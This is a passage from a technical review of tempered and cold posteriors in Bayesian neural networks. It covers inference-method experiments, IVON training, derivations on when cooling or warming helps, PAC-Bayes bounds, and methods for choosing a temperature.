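Unlike the linear-regression error, this error affects the mean prediction as well as its variance. Tempering only the likelihood, by multiplying the KL term by $T$, reduces the penalty for moving the weights away from zero to $Tc\sqrt{M}$. Cooling the whole posterior, by contrast, would help little in the linear network, because the MAP estimate incurs the same penalty. Coker and colleagues suggest that the common practice of reducing the KL weight may work by undoing this excessive regularisation.

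Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which the theorem does not cover. A ReLU unit has a positive average output even when its incoming weights have mean zero, and that average depends on the input. Moving the mean of every outgoing weight to $1/\sqrt{M}$ therefore makes the network's average output vary with the input, and it adds only 1/2 to the KL divergence from the prior, whatever the width. Coker and colleagues use this to construct a dataset on which a wide ReLU network does not revert to the prior. In their experiments, wider ReLU networks still fitted every dataset worse than narrower ones did, but their predictions approached the prior on only some of the datasets.

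The mathematical bounds are also too loose for networks of ordinary size. They guarantee reversion in a network with $L$ hidden layers only if the width grows faster than the number of examples to the power $L+1$. In practice, reversion can occur at much smaller widths. With two training points at −1 and +1 and one hidden layer of more than about 1,000 units, the mean prediction stayed within roughly 0.01 of the prior's.

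### Seven inference methods on the same models

If approximate inference contributes to the cold posterior effect, the benefit of cooling should change when only the inference method changes. Cheng and colleagues tested this with seven inference methods and four prior families (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t). They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at temperatures from 1 to one ten-millionth. They used no data augmentation, which removes one of the main rival explanations for the effect.

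Two of the methods are mean-field. Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight by ordinary gradient descent, and IVON learns them with an update that also uses the curvature of the loss. A third method is a Laplace approximation that linearises the network and ignores correlations between weights.

The other four methods train a group of networks, called particles, together. Each network moves towards higher posterior density while a repulsive force keeps the networks apart. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) and Wasserstein gradient descent (WGD) differ in how they compute these forces. Each has a parameter-space version, which separates the weights of the networks, and a function-space version, which separates their outputs.

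| Methods | Benefit from cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | Strong | Weakest, even at their best temperatures |
| Laplace | Mixed | Good NLL, poor calibration |
| SVGD and WGD on weights | Little | Often equal to or better than SGD |
| SVGD and WGD on outputs | Slight | Often equal to or better than SGD |

The prior family made little difference within any one method. For mean-field inference, this agrees with Fortuin and colleagues' earlier finding that heavy-tailed priors helped only under SG-MCMC. The Laplace result is less clear than the others. Cheng and colleagues call its cold posterior effect pronounced when they present the results but mixed in their conclusion, and they attribute a spike in some of its curves to the tuning.

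The strong effect in the mean-field methods is good evidence that inference matters, because the architectures, likelihood and priors were the same throughout. It also fits the linear-regression theory. Some effect under the Laplace approximation fits the theory too, because ignoring correlations in that approximation gives each weight a variance equal to the reciprocal of its diagonal entry in the precision matrix, as in MFVI.

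The weak effect in the particle methods is harder to interpret. In a space with millions of dimensions, networks can be so far apart that the repulsion between them nearly vanishes. Each network then just moves toward a peak of the posterior, and the peaks of a cold posterior are in the same places at every temperature. Such an ensemble would show no cold posterior effect even if it approximated the posterior poorly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that repelling outputs keeps the networks functionally different, which could explain why temperature matters somewhat more when outputs are repelled.

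The experiments also used prior families with fixed scales, so a family could look unhelpful because its scale was wrong, and they did not include correlated, hierarchical or learned priors. The tuning budget was small, with three random seeds per setting. The researchers chose the settings by validation accuracy, which can select runs with poor NLL or calibration. They recommend that practitioners choose the inference method and tune the temperature before working on simple prior families. This advice is reasonable for these methods, but the experiments provide little evidence about how much the prior matters under exact inference.

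### Temperature in large-scale variational training

IVON did much better in the hands of its developers. It minimises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q[\bar{\ell}(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss per training example and $\lambda$ is called the effective sample size. Setting $\lambda$ to the number of training examples $n$ gives the standard variational objective, and other values correspond to a temperature of $T = n/\lambda$.

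On paper, changing $\lambda$ tempers only the likelihood. In practice, IVON's users fix a weight-decay coefficient $\delta$ instead of a prior variance, and the variance of each weight is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(h + \delta)},$$

where $h$ is a running estimate of the curvature of the loss. The implied prior variance is $1/(\lambda\delta)$, so raising $\lambda$ with $\delta$ fixed narrows the prior too. The result is a cold posterior, not a likelihood-tempered one.

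Shen and colleagues set $\lambda = n$, which gives T = 1, except when fine-tuning on small datasets. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, a ResNet-50 trained this way had 77.5% accuracy and an NLL of 0.869, against 76.6% and 0.917 for SGD. A GPT-2 language model with 773 million weights reached a validation perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for the usual optimiser, AdamW (lower is better). Mean-field training at T = 1 can therefore work well in very large networks. The experiments did not compare T = 1 with other temperatures, so they do not show that it is the best choice.

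Part of the contrast with Cheng and colleagues may come from tuning. IVON's starting value for $h$ determines how much noise it adds to the weights at first. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues report 9.9% accuracy with a starting value of 0.001, 86.7% with 0.01 and 92.7% with 0.5. At $\lambda = n$, raising the starting value from 0.001 to 0.5 cuts the initial standard deviation of a weight from about 0.13 to 0.006. Raising $\lambda$ about 400-fold would have the same effect on the initial noise, so cooling can rescue a run that starts with too much noise. Cheng and colleagues tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size, but not the starting value of $h$.

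Later users of IVON have chosen different temperatures. *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (2026) keeps $\lambda = n$ on both of its datasets for spiking networks that recognise spoken words. In astronomy, *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (2025) notes that a larger $\lambda$ may be necessary for good predictions.

Fine-tuning a language model is a natural case for a colder posterior because the dataset is often small, and setting $\lambda = n$ can then add enough noise to disrupt weights that were already good. Shen and colleagues found that a larger $\lambda$ could improve performance and stabilise short training runs on very small datasets, but they warn that if $\lambda$ is too large, the distribution collapses and offers little benefit.

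One can also change the temperature after training. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small set of weights added to Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, on elementary science questions. They tested it on college-level science, computing and mathematics questions. Dividing the posterior variance by five at test time raised average accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9% and NLL from 1.27 to 1.28. The linear theory would suggest a warmer posterior for unfamiliar questions. The accuracy gain instead favours a colder one, but it is small compared with the variation between runs, and the NLL barely changed.

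In reinforcement learning, $\lambda$ is now used to control exploration. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) trained language models with seven billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Their most successful method divides the 16 attempts at each problem among four networks drawn from the IVON distribution, which makes the attempts more varied. With $\lambda = 10^9$, the Olmo-3 model averaged 44.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.0% for the standard method without weight noise. At $10^{10}$ the score fell to 41.4%, and at $10^8$ training collapsed. The researchers used $\lambda = 10^{10}$ for a second model, Qwen2.5-Math, and advise tuning $\lambda$ for each model.

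If each problem counts as one observation, $\lambda = 10^9$ corresponds to a temperature of about 0.00002. That number means little here because the loss comes from rewards and is not the negative log-likelihood of any data, so T = 1 has no special status. After an initial round of supervised training, fewer than 8% of the curvature estimates in the Olmo-3 model had moved more than 10% from their common starting value. The width of the fitted distribution at that stage therefore depended little on the data and was mostly a noise level that the researchers had chosen through $\lambda$ and the starting value of $h$.

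## When tempering improves generalisation, and how a temperature is chosen

A wrong prior or a wrong likelihood can make either a colder or a warmer posterior predict better. If the posterior is computed exactly, a short calculation gives the direction. It uses the power $b = 1/T$, so a cold posterior has $b$ above 1, and it tempers only the likelihood:

$$p_b(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)^b\, p(w)}{Z_b}.$$

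### Cooling always lowers the average training loss

Let $\hat{L}(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ be the average training loss of the network with weights $w$, and let $\mathbb{E}_b$ be an average over the tempered posterior. Differentiating the log density gives

$$\frac{d}{db}\log p_b(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = -n\left(\hat{L}(w) - \mathbb{E}_b[\hat{L}]\right),$$

where the second term comes from the constant $Z_b$. Raising $b$ therefore moves probability towards networks that fit the training data better than the posterior's average. For any quantity $f(w)$ that does not itself depend on $b$, it follows that

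$$\frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}_b[f] = -n\,\mathrm{Cov}_b(f, \hat{L}).$$

Choosing $f = \hat{L}$ turns the covariance into a variance:

$$\frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}_b[\hat{L}] = -n\,\mathrm{Var}_b(\hat{L}).$$

A variance is never negative, so cooling never worsens the average fit to the training data. The derivative is zero only if every network in the posterior has the same training loss, in which case the posterior equals the prior.

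In the earlier example with four observations of one number, the average training loss exceeds its minimum by 0.61 at T = 10, 0.12 at T = 1 and 0.012 at T = 0.1.

### When the test loss falls too

The test loss of the posterior predictive is

$$B(b) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log \mathbb{E}_b[p(y \mid x, w)]\right],$$

where $(x,y)$ is a fresh example from the real source of the data. Applying the covariance rule with $f = p(y \mid x, w)$ gives

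$$\frac{dB}{db} = n\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_b\big(p(y \mid x, w),\, \hat{L}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_b[p(y \mid x, w)]}\right].$$

The ratio $p(y \mid x, w)/\mathbb{E}_b[p(y \mid x, w)]$ is exactly the factor by which Bayes' rule would reweight each network after seeing the fresh example. Writing $\mathbb{E}_{b,(x,y)}$ for an average over the posterior after that update, we get

$$\frac{dB}{db} = n\left(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{b,(x,y)}[\hat{L}] - \mathbb{E}_b[\hat{L}]\right).$$

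A little cooling thus improves predictions exactly when updating the posterior on one new example would, on average, lower the loss on the old training examples, which means that the posterior underfits the training data. If the update would raise that loss, the posterior overfits, and warming helps.

This agrees with the theorem that favours T = 1. If the fresh label follows the Bayesian predictive distribution, then averaging the updated posteriors over all possible labels returns the posterior before the update, so the two terms are equal and the derivative at T = 1 is zero.

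In the example with four observations, the Bayesian predictive distribution for a fifth has mean 0.8 and variance 1.2. If new observations really have mean 0.8 and variance $v$, the derivative of the expected log predictive density with respect to T is $(v - 1.2)/18$ at T = 1. Cooling therefore helps if new observations vary less than the predictive distribution implies, and warming helps if they vary more.

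The same argument applies to a cold posterior, which also tempers the prior. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) shows that the posterior energy $U$ then replaces the summed training loss. Cooling helps if a fresh example would, on average, lower the energy.

### Does the cold posterior effect mean underfitting?

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting*, proved the two results for a tempered likelihood. They define a cold posterior effect as a negative derivative of the test loss with respect to $b$ at $b = 1$. They call a posterior underfitted if some other posterior has both a lower average training loss and a lower test loss. Under these definitions, a cold posterior effect implies underfitting, because cooling always lowers the training loss and, when the effect is present, also lowers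 the test loss.

The result therefore comes close to restating the effect and does not identify its cause. The necessary condition is also weak. It requires the average training loss at T = 1 to be above the lowest loss of any single weight setting, and almost any posterior with some spread satisfies this. A more useful consequence is that a wrong model is not enough to produce the effect, because if the error makes the posterior overfit, the best temperature moves above 1.

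They showed that both cold and warm posteriors can predict better in linear regression, where the posterior can be computed exactly. The true coefficients were all 1, the noise variance was 1, and each training set had five observations, fewer than the number of coefficients. Assuming a noise variance of 3 produced a cold posterior effect, and so did a prior concentrated too tightly around zero. Assuming a noise variance of 0.15 made a warm posterior predict better. With 50 observations, the effect of overestimating the noise was much weaker.

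The image experiments, which *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* describes in more detail, used SG-MCMC. On MNIST, a convolutional network with about 108,000 weights and a very narrow prior ($\sigma = 0.0005$) fitted the training data badly and showed a strong cold posterior effect. Doubling the logits inside the softmax, which makes the likelihood more confident, weakened the effect. Using the standard prior ($\sigma = 1$) or a network with five times as many weights also weakened it.

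These results confirm that strong regularisation can cause the effect. They do not support Wenzel and colleagues' complaint about the $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ prior, since the effect was milder with that prior here.

The finding about network size also seems to contradict the results of Wenzel and colleagues, whose larger networks predicted best at lower temperatures. Zhang and colleagues point out that those earlier experiments cooled the prior as well as the likelihood. Cooling both strengthens the regularisation too, so it need not reduce the training loss, and underfitting may not be the reason cooling helps.

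Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that a derivative at T = 1 describes only the effect of small temperature changes. If the test loss first rises as the temperature falls and then drops well below its starting value, there is no cold posterior effect by their definition, even though a cold posterior predicts best.

### Generalisation bounds and the average single network

A different theory, PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), gives guarantees that hold for any source of data, whether or not the model is right. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the test loss in terms of the training loss and the posterior's distance from a prior fixed before seeing the data.

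One standard version applies to losses between 0 and 1. Let $L(w)$ be the expected loss of network $w$ on fresh data, and let $b$ be chosen in advance.

1. For a fixed $w$, the training loss is an average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\, e^{bn(L(w) - \hat{L}(w))} \le e^{b^2 n/8}$.
2. Averaging over the prior preserves this inequality. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, the prior average of $e^{bn(L - \hat{L})}$ is at most $e^{b^2 n/8}/\delta$.
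3. For any function $g$ and any distribution $q$, $\mathbb{E}_q[g] \le \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^g]$. Taking $g = bn(L - \hat{L})$ and dividing by $bn$ gives, for every $q$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L] \le \mathbb{E}_q[\hat{L}] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log(1/\delta)}{bn} + \frac{b}{8}.$$

Only the first two terms depend on $q$. Minimising them is the variational problem with weight $1/b$ on the KL term, so the best $q$ has a density proportional to $p(w)\,e^{-bn\hat{L}(w)}$. If $\hat{L}$ is the negative log-likelihood, this is the likelihood-tempered posterior. But the log loss has no upper limit, so a guarantee for it needs further assumptions.

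This argument does not single out $b = 1$. For a given $q$, and ignoring the small term $\log(1/\delta)$, the bound is tightest at $b = \sqrt{8\,\mathrm{KL}/n}$. With 50,000 training examples and a divergence of 1,000, this gives $b = 0.4$, a warm temperature of 2.5, and the bound on the test loss is 0.1 above the training loss. With a divergence of 25,000, it gives $b = 2$, which is cold, and the gap is 0.5. The gap at the tightest point is always $b/4$, so the bound is tightest at a cold temperature only when its guarantee is already very loose.

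Learning the prior from part of the data can make the divergence smaller. In the usual approach, $n$ then counts only the remaining examples, and the smaller divergence does not always make up for the smaller $n$. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* includes a recursive bound that keeps the information from the earlier examples.

A more basic limitation of these bounds as an account of cold posteriors is that their left-hand side, $\mathbb{E}_q[L]$, is the expected loss of a single network drawn at random from $q$, whereas a Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many. By Jensen's inequality, the log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the individual networks. For example, if two networks give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.20, but the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

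The average single network also has a different best temperature. By the covariance rule,

$$\frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}_b[L] = -n\,\mathrm{Cov}_b(L, \hat{L}),$$

so cooling helps it for as long as networks with a lower training loss also tend to have a lower test loss. In the earlier example with one observation of an unknown mean, a single draw from the cooled posterior has an expected extra loss of $(1+T)/2$. This is 1 at T = 1 and falls to 0.5 at T = 0. A theory of the average single network would therefore recommend T = 0 there, although the averaged prediction is best at T = 1.

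### When a warm posterior is the remedy

Statisticians who work with misspecified models usually recommend temperatures above 1. In a well-known example, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that ordinary Bayesian linear regression can overfit badly.

In their main experiment, a coin flip decides whether a data point's inputs and output are all zero. For the other points, the output is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/20. The model wrongly assumes the same noise variance everywhere, but it contains the true regression function. The analyst averages over models with up to 50 inputs, only four of which affect the output.

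Although the points at zero lie exactly on the true line, they led the posterior to favour models with many irrelevant inputs, and the predictions had large squared errors and were overconfident. The posterior recovered with more data, but this took longer when the analyst allowed 100 inputs. Standard Bayes did very well when the noise really was constant.

The remedy was to temper the likelihood with a power below 1, called the learning rate. The Safe Bayes method chooses this power by going through the data in order. For each candidate power, it predicts each observation from the posterior given the earlier ones and adds up the losses, then selects the power with the lowest total. In a version of the experiment with polynomials and 100 data points, it chose a power of about 0.4, or T = 2.5. Safe Bayes needed about twice as many observations as it did under the correct model, which is reasonable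 because half of the points carried almost no information.

Safe Bayes adds up the average loss of single parameter settings or, in another version, the loss at the posterior mean. The method depends on using one of these rather than the loss of the averaged prediction. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose the power by cross-validation, squared error worked but log loss gave terrible predictions. Choosing the power by maximising the marginal likelihood also failed.

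This happens because the overfitted posterior predicts well under log loss. Many uncertain coefficients add variance to a prediction where the inputs are far from zero, but none where all the inputs are zero. The average over the posterior can therefore approximate noise that varies with the input, which no single model in the family can do. Grünwald and van Ommen write that standard Bayes is "just fine" for anyone interested in log loss.

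So this example is consistent with the cold posterior effect, which researchers usually measure by the NLL or accuracy of an averaged prediction. It shows that the best temperature for the same model and data can depend on the purpose.

Warming also helped in some experiments with a correct likelihood but a poor prior. When the true coefficients were far smaller than was typical under the prior, Safe Bayes beat standard Bayes in a regression that used all 50 inputs. Tempering the likelihood at a high temperature shrinks the coefficients towards zero, which made up for a prior that was too wide.

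### Noisy labels in the worst case

Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, calculate how much harm too little regularisation can do. They study a rule that chooses the distribution $Q$ over classifiers that minimises

$$n\,H(\hat{e}(Q)) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi),$$

where $\hat{e}(Q)$ is the average training error of classifiers drawn from $Q$, $\Pi$ is the prior, and $H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ is the entropy of an error rate in bits. The balance parameter $\lambda$ multiplies the KL term, so it acts much like a temperature, with values above 1 being warm.

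At $\lambda = 1$, the rule gives the posterior of a model in which every label flips with the same unknown probability, estimated by maximum marginal likelihood.

Now suppose that some distribution close to the prior has a test error of $e^*$. For $\lambda \le 1$, even with unlimited data, the error of the rule can be as high as

$$1 - 2^{-H(e^*)/\lambda}.$$

A more complicated formula covers $\lambda > 1$. With $e^* = 10\%$, the two formulas give:

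| Balance parameter λ | Worst-case error with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 12% |

No fixed $\lambda$ brings the worst case down to 10%. To guarantee that, $\lambda$ has to grow with the number of examples $n$, ideally at about the rate of $\sqrt{n}$. If it grows as fast as $n$ or faster, the rule can underfit badly, because the KL term keeps $Q$ too close to the prior. In Bayesian terms, a growing $\lambda$ amounts to changing the prior on the flip probability as $n$ grows. Any fixed prior leads back to the behaviour at $\lambda = 1$.

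The worst case is an artificial problem with one good classifier and an infinite list of bad ones, some of which fit the noisy labels by luck. The result concerns the error of a classifier drawn at random, so it does not cover the NLL of an averaged prediction. Zhu and colleagues prove that the full Bayesian posterior can fail at least as badly in such problems, but it is not known whether a growing $\lambda$ also fixes that posterior.

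The formula does fit one pattern in the neural network experiments. The worst-case error at $\lambda = 1$ goes to zero as the attainable error $e^*$ does, so label noise creates the risk that a warm posterior guards against. Benchmark labels are very clean, and the cold posterior effect reversed when Aitchison added noise to them.

### In large samples temperature may hardly matter

In a classical model with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior becomes so narrow that its exact width has little influence on predictions. Ng and colleagues quote a result of Sumio Watanabe for the expected test loss in large samples. In excess of the loss of the best single parameter setting, it is approximately

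$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{c - \nu(b)}{b} + \nu(b)\right],$$

where $c$ and $\nu(b)$ are constants of the problem that do not depend on $n$. In a correct classical model with $d$ parameters, both equal $d/2$, so $b$ cancels and the excess is $d/2n$ at every temperature.

In the example with an unknown mean, the gap in extra loss between T = 0 and T = 1 shrinks quickly as the number of observations grows. With one observation, the extra loss is 0.500 at T = 0 and 0.347 at T = 1. With 100 observations, it is 0.00500 and 0.00498.

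Ng and colleagues report that McLatchie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by a different route. If the posterior concentrates on the best parameters and the sample is at least moderately large, predictions barely improve once $b$ is large enough.

We can conclude little about a ResNet on CIFAR-10 from either result. The network has more weights than the dataset has images, and its posterior keeps much of the prior's spread in directions that the data do not constrain. The theory of McLatchie and colleagues does not extend to such models. Watanabe's formula allows for them, but nobody knows how $\nu(b)$ depends on $b$ in a neural network, so we cannot use the formula to predict the best temperature.

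### Searching for a temperature, or fitting one

The usual way to choose a temperature is a grid search, which means holding out some labelled data, sampling the posterior at each candidate temperature, and keeping the temperature with the best held-out score. This requires no theory of why tempering helps, but it does require a separate sampling run for every temperature. Ng and colleagues report 327 minutes per run for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, so ten temperatures would take more than two days.

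They propose fitting the temperature by ordinary training instead, using a rearrangement of the tempered likelihood:

$$p(y \mid x, w)^b = \frac{p(y \mid x, w)^b}{S_b(x, w)} \times S_b(x, w), \qquad S_b(x, w) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, w)^b.$$

The fraction is a proper likelihood, since it sums to one over the classes. One can assign the remaining factors $S_b$ to the prior, which then depends on the training images but not on their labels. In the earlier two-class example at T = 0.5, $S_b$ was 0.58 for an unsure network and 0.98 for a confident one, so the new prior favours confident networks.

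Zhang and colleagues use the same rearrangement to argue that a tempered posterior is fully Bayesian. The rearrangement answers the objection of Wenzel and colleagues that a tempered likelihood is not normalised. But the new prior changes with the temperature and the training images, and predictions usually still come from the original likelihood, so few people would have chosen this model for its own sake.

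The fitting method maximises the new likelihood over $w$ and $b$ together by stochastic gradient descent, stopping when the fit to a validation set no longer improves. It then discards the weights, keeps $b$, and samples the posterior once at $T = 1/b$. For the ResNet-20, finding the temperature took 35 minutes, and the whole procedure was about nine times faster than the grid search. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five repetitions.

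| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SGD network | 99.05% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| T = 1 | 99.28% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Fitted temperature | 99.38% | 89.9% | 92.8% |
| Grid search | 99.32% | 89.9% | 92.8% |

The fitted temperature did as well as the grid search on images. On three small regression datasets its squared errors were slightly higher, and on one of them, the concrete strength dataset, T = 1 was best. The CIFAR-10 results also include a mild cold posterior effect without data augmentation, which Izmailov and colleagues did not find when they reran the original code.

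A weakness of the method is that, for classifiers, the likelihood alone cannot determine $b$. A network can double all its logits by doubling the weights and biases of its last layer, and halving $b$ then leaves the new likelihood unchanged. The fitted value therefore depends on where training starts and when it stops. The reported values are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the average fitted $b$ was 10.4 with a standard error of 9.5. Accuracy varied little between the same runs, so the method probably succeeds there because predictions are about equally good across a wide range of cold temperatures.

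This problem does not arise in regression with a known noise variance, because $b$ rescales that variance and the size of the errors determines it. The theoretical support is also for regression, with a linear model and predictions that use the rescaled noise.

### The best temperature depends on the score

The best temperature can depend on the score used to choose it. Suppose a two-class network classifies 98% of test images correctly at two temperatures, but always assigns its predicted class a probability of 93% at the warmer one and 99.99% at the colder one.

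| Score | Warmer (93% confident) | Colder (99.99% confident) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| NLL | 0.124 | 0.184 |

Accuracy is the same at both temperatures. Calibration error is lower at the colder one, because its 99.99% confidence is closer to the 98% accuracy than 93% is. The warmer temperature has the lower NLL, because each mistake made at 99.99% confidence adds 9.2 to the total, and these few mistakes outweigh the small gain on the other images.

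Such disagreements occur in both directions in real networks. In the HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues on IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL, but calibration error was slightly lower at colder temperatures. Ng and colleagues' summary of the large comparison of priors by Fortuin and colleagues says that calibration error tended to be lower at warmer temperatures. There was no general trend with temperature in detecting inputs unlike the training data.

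Ng and colleagues add an example in which changing only the measure of distance between the true distribution and the prediction changes the best temperature. The data are normal with mean zero, and the model is given the variance but infers the mean. Under the 2-Wasserstein distance, the best temperature is 0, because any uncertainty about the mean makes the prediction wider than the true distribution. Under the KL divergence, which corresponds to NLL, the best temperature is usually neither 0 nor 1 and depends on how far the sample mean is from zero. They present this as a case in which T = 1 is not optimal even though the model is correct, but the theorem in favour of T = 1 does not cover a fixed true mean.

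Some statisticians instead choose the temperature so that, for example, 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Their methods usually compute the posterior many times, which is impractical for large networks.

The choice of held-out data matters as much as the choice of score. A temperature tuned on ordinary test images may be too cold for unfamiliar images, as the linear theory of mean-field inference predicts. It may also be too warm for noisy images, as in the MNIST experiment of Izmailov and colleagues.
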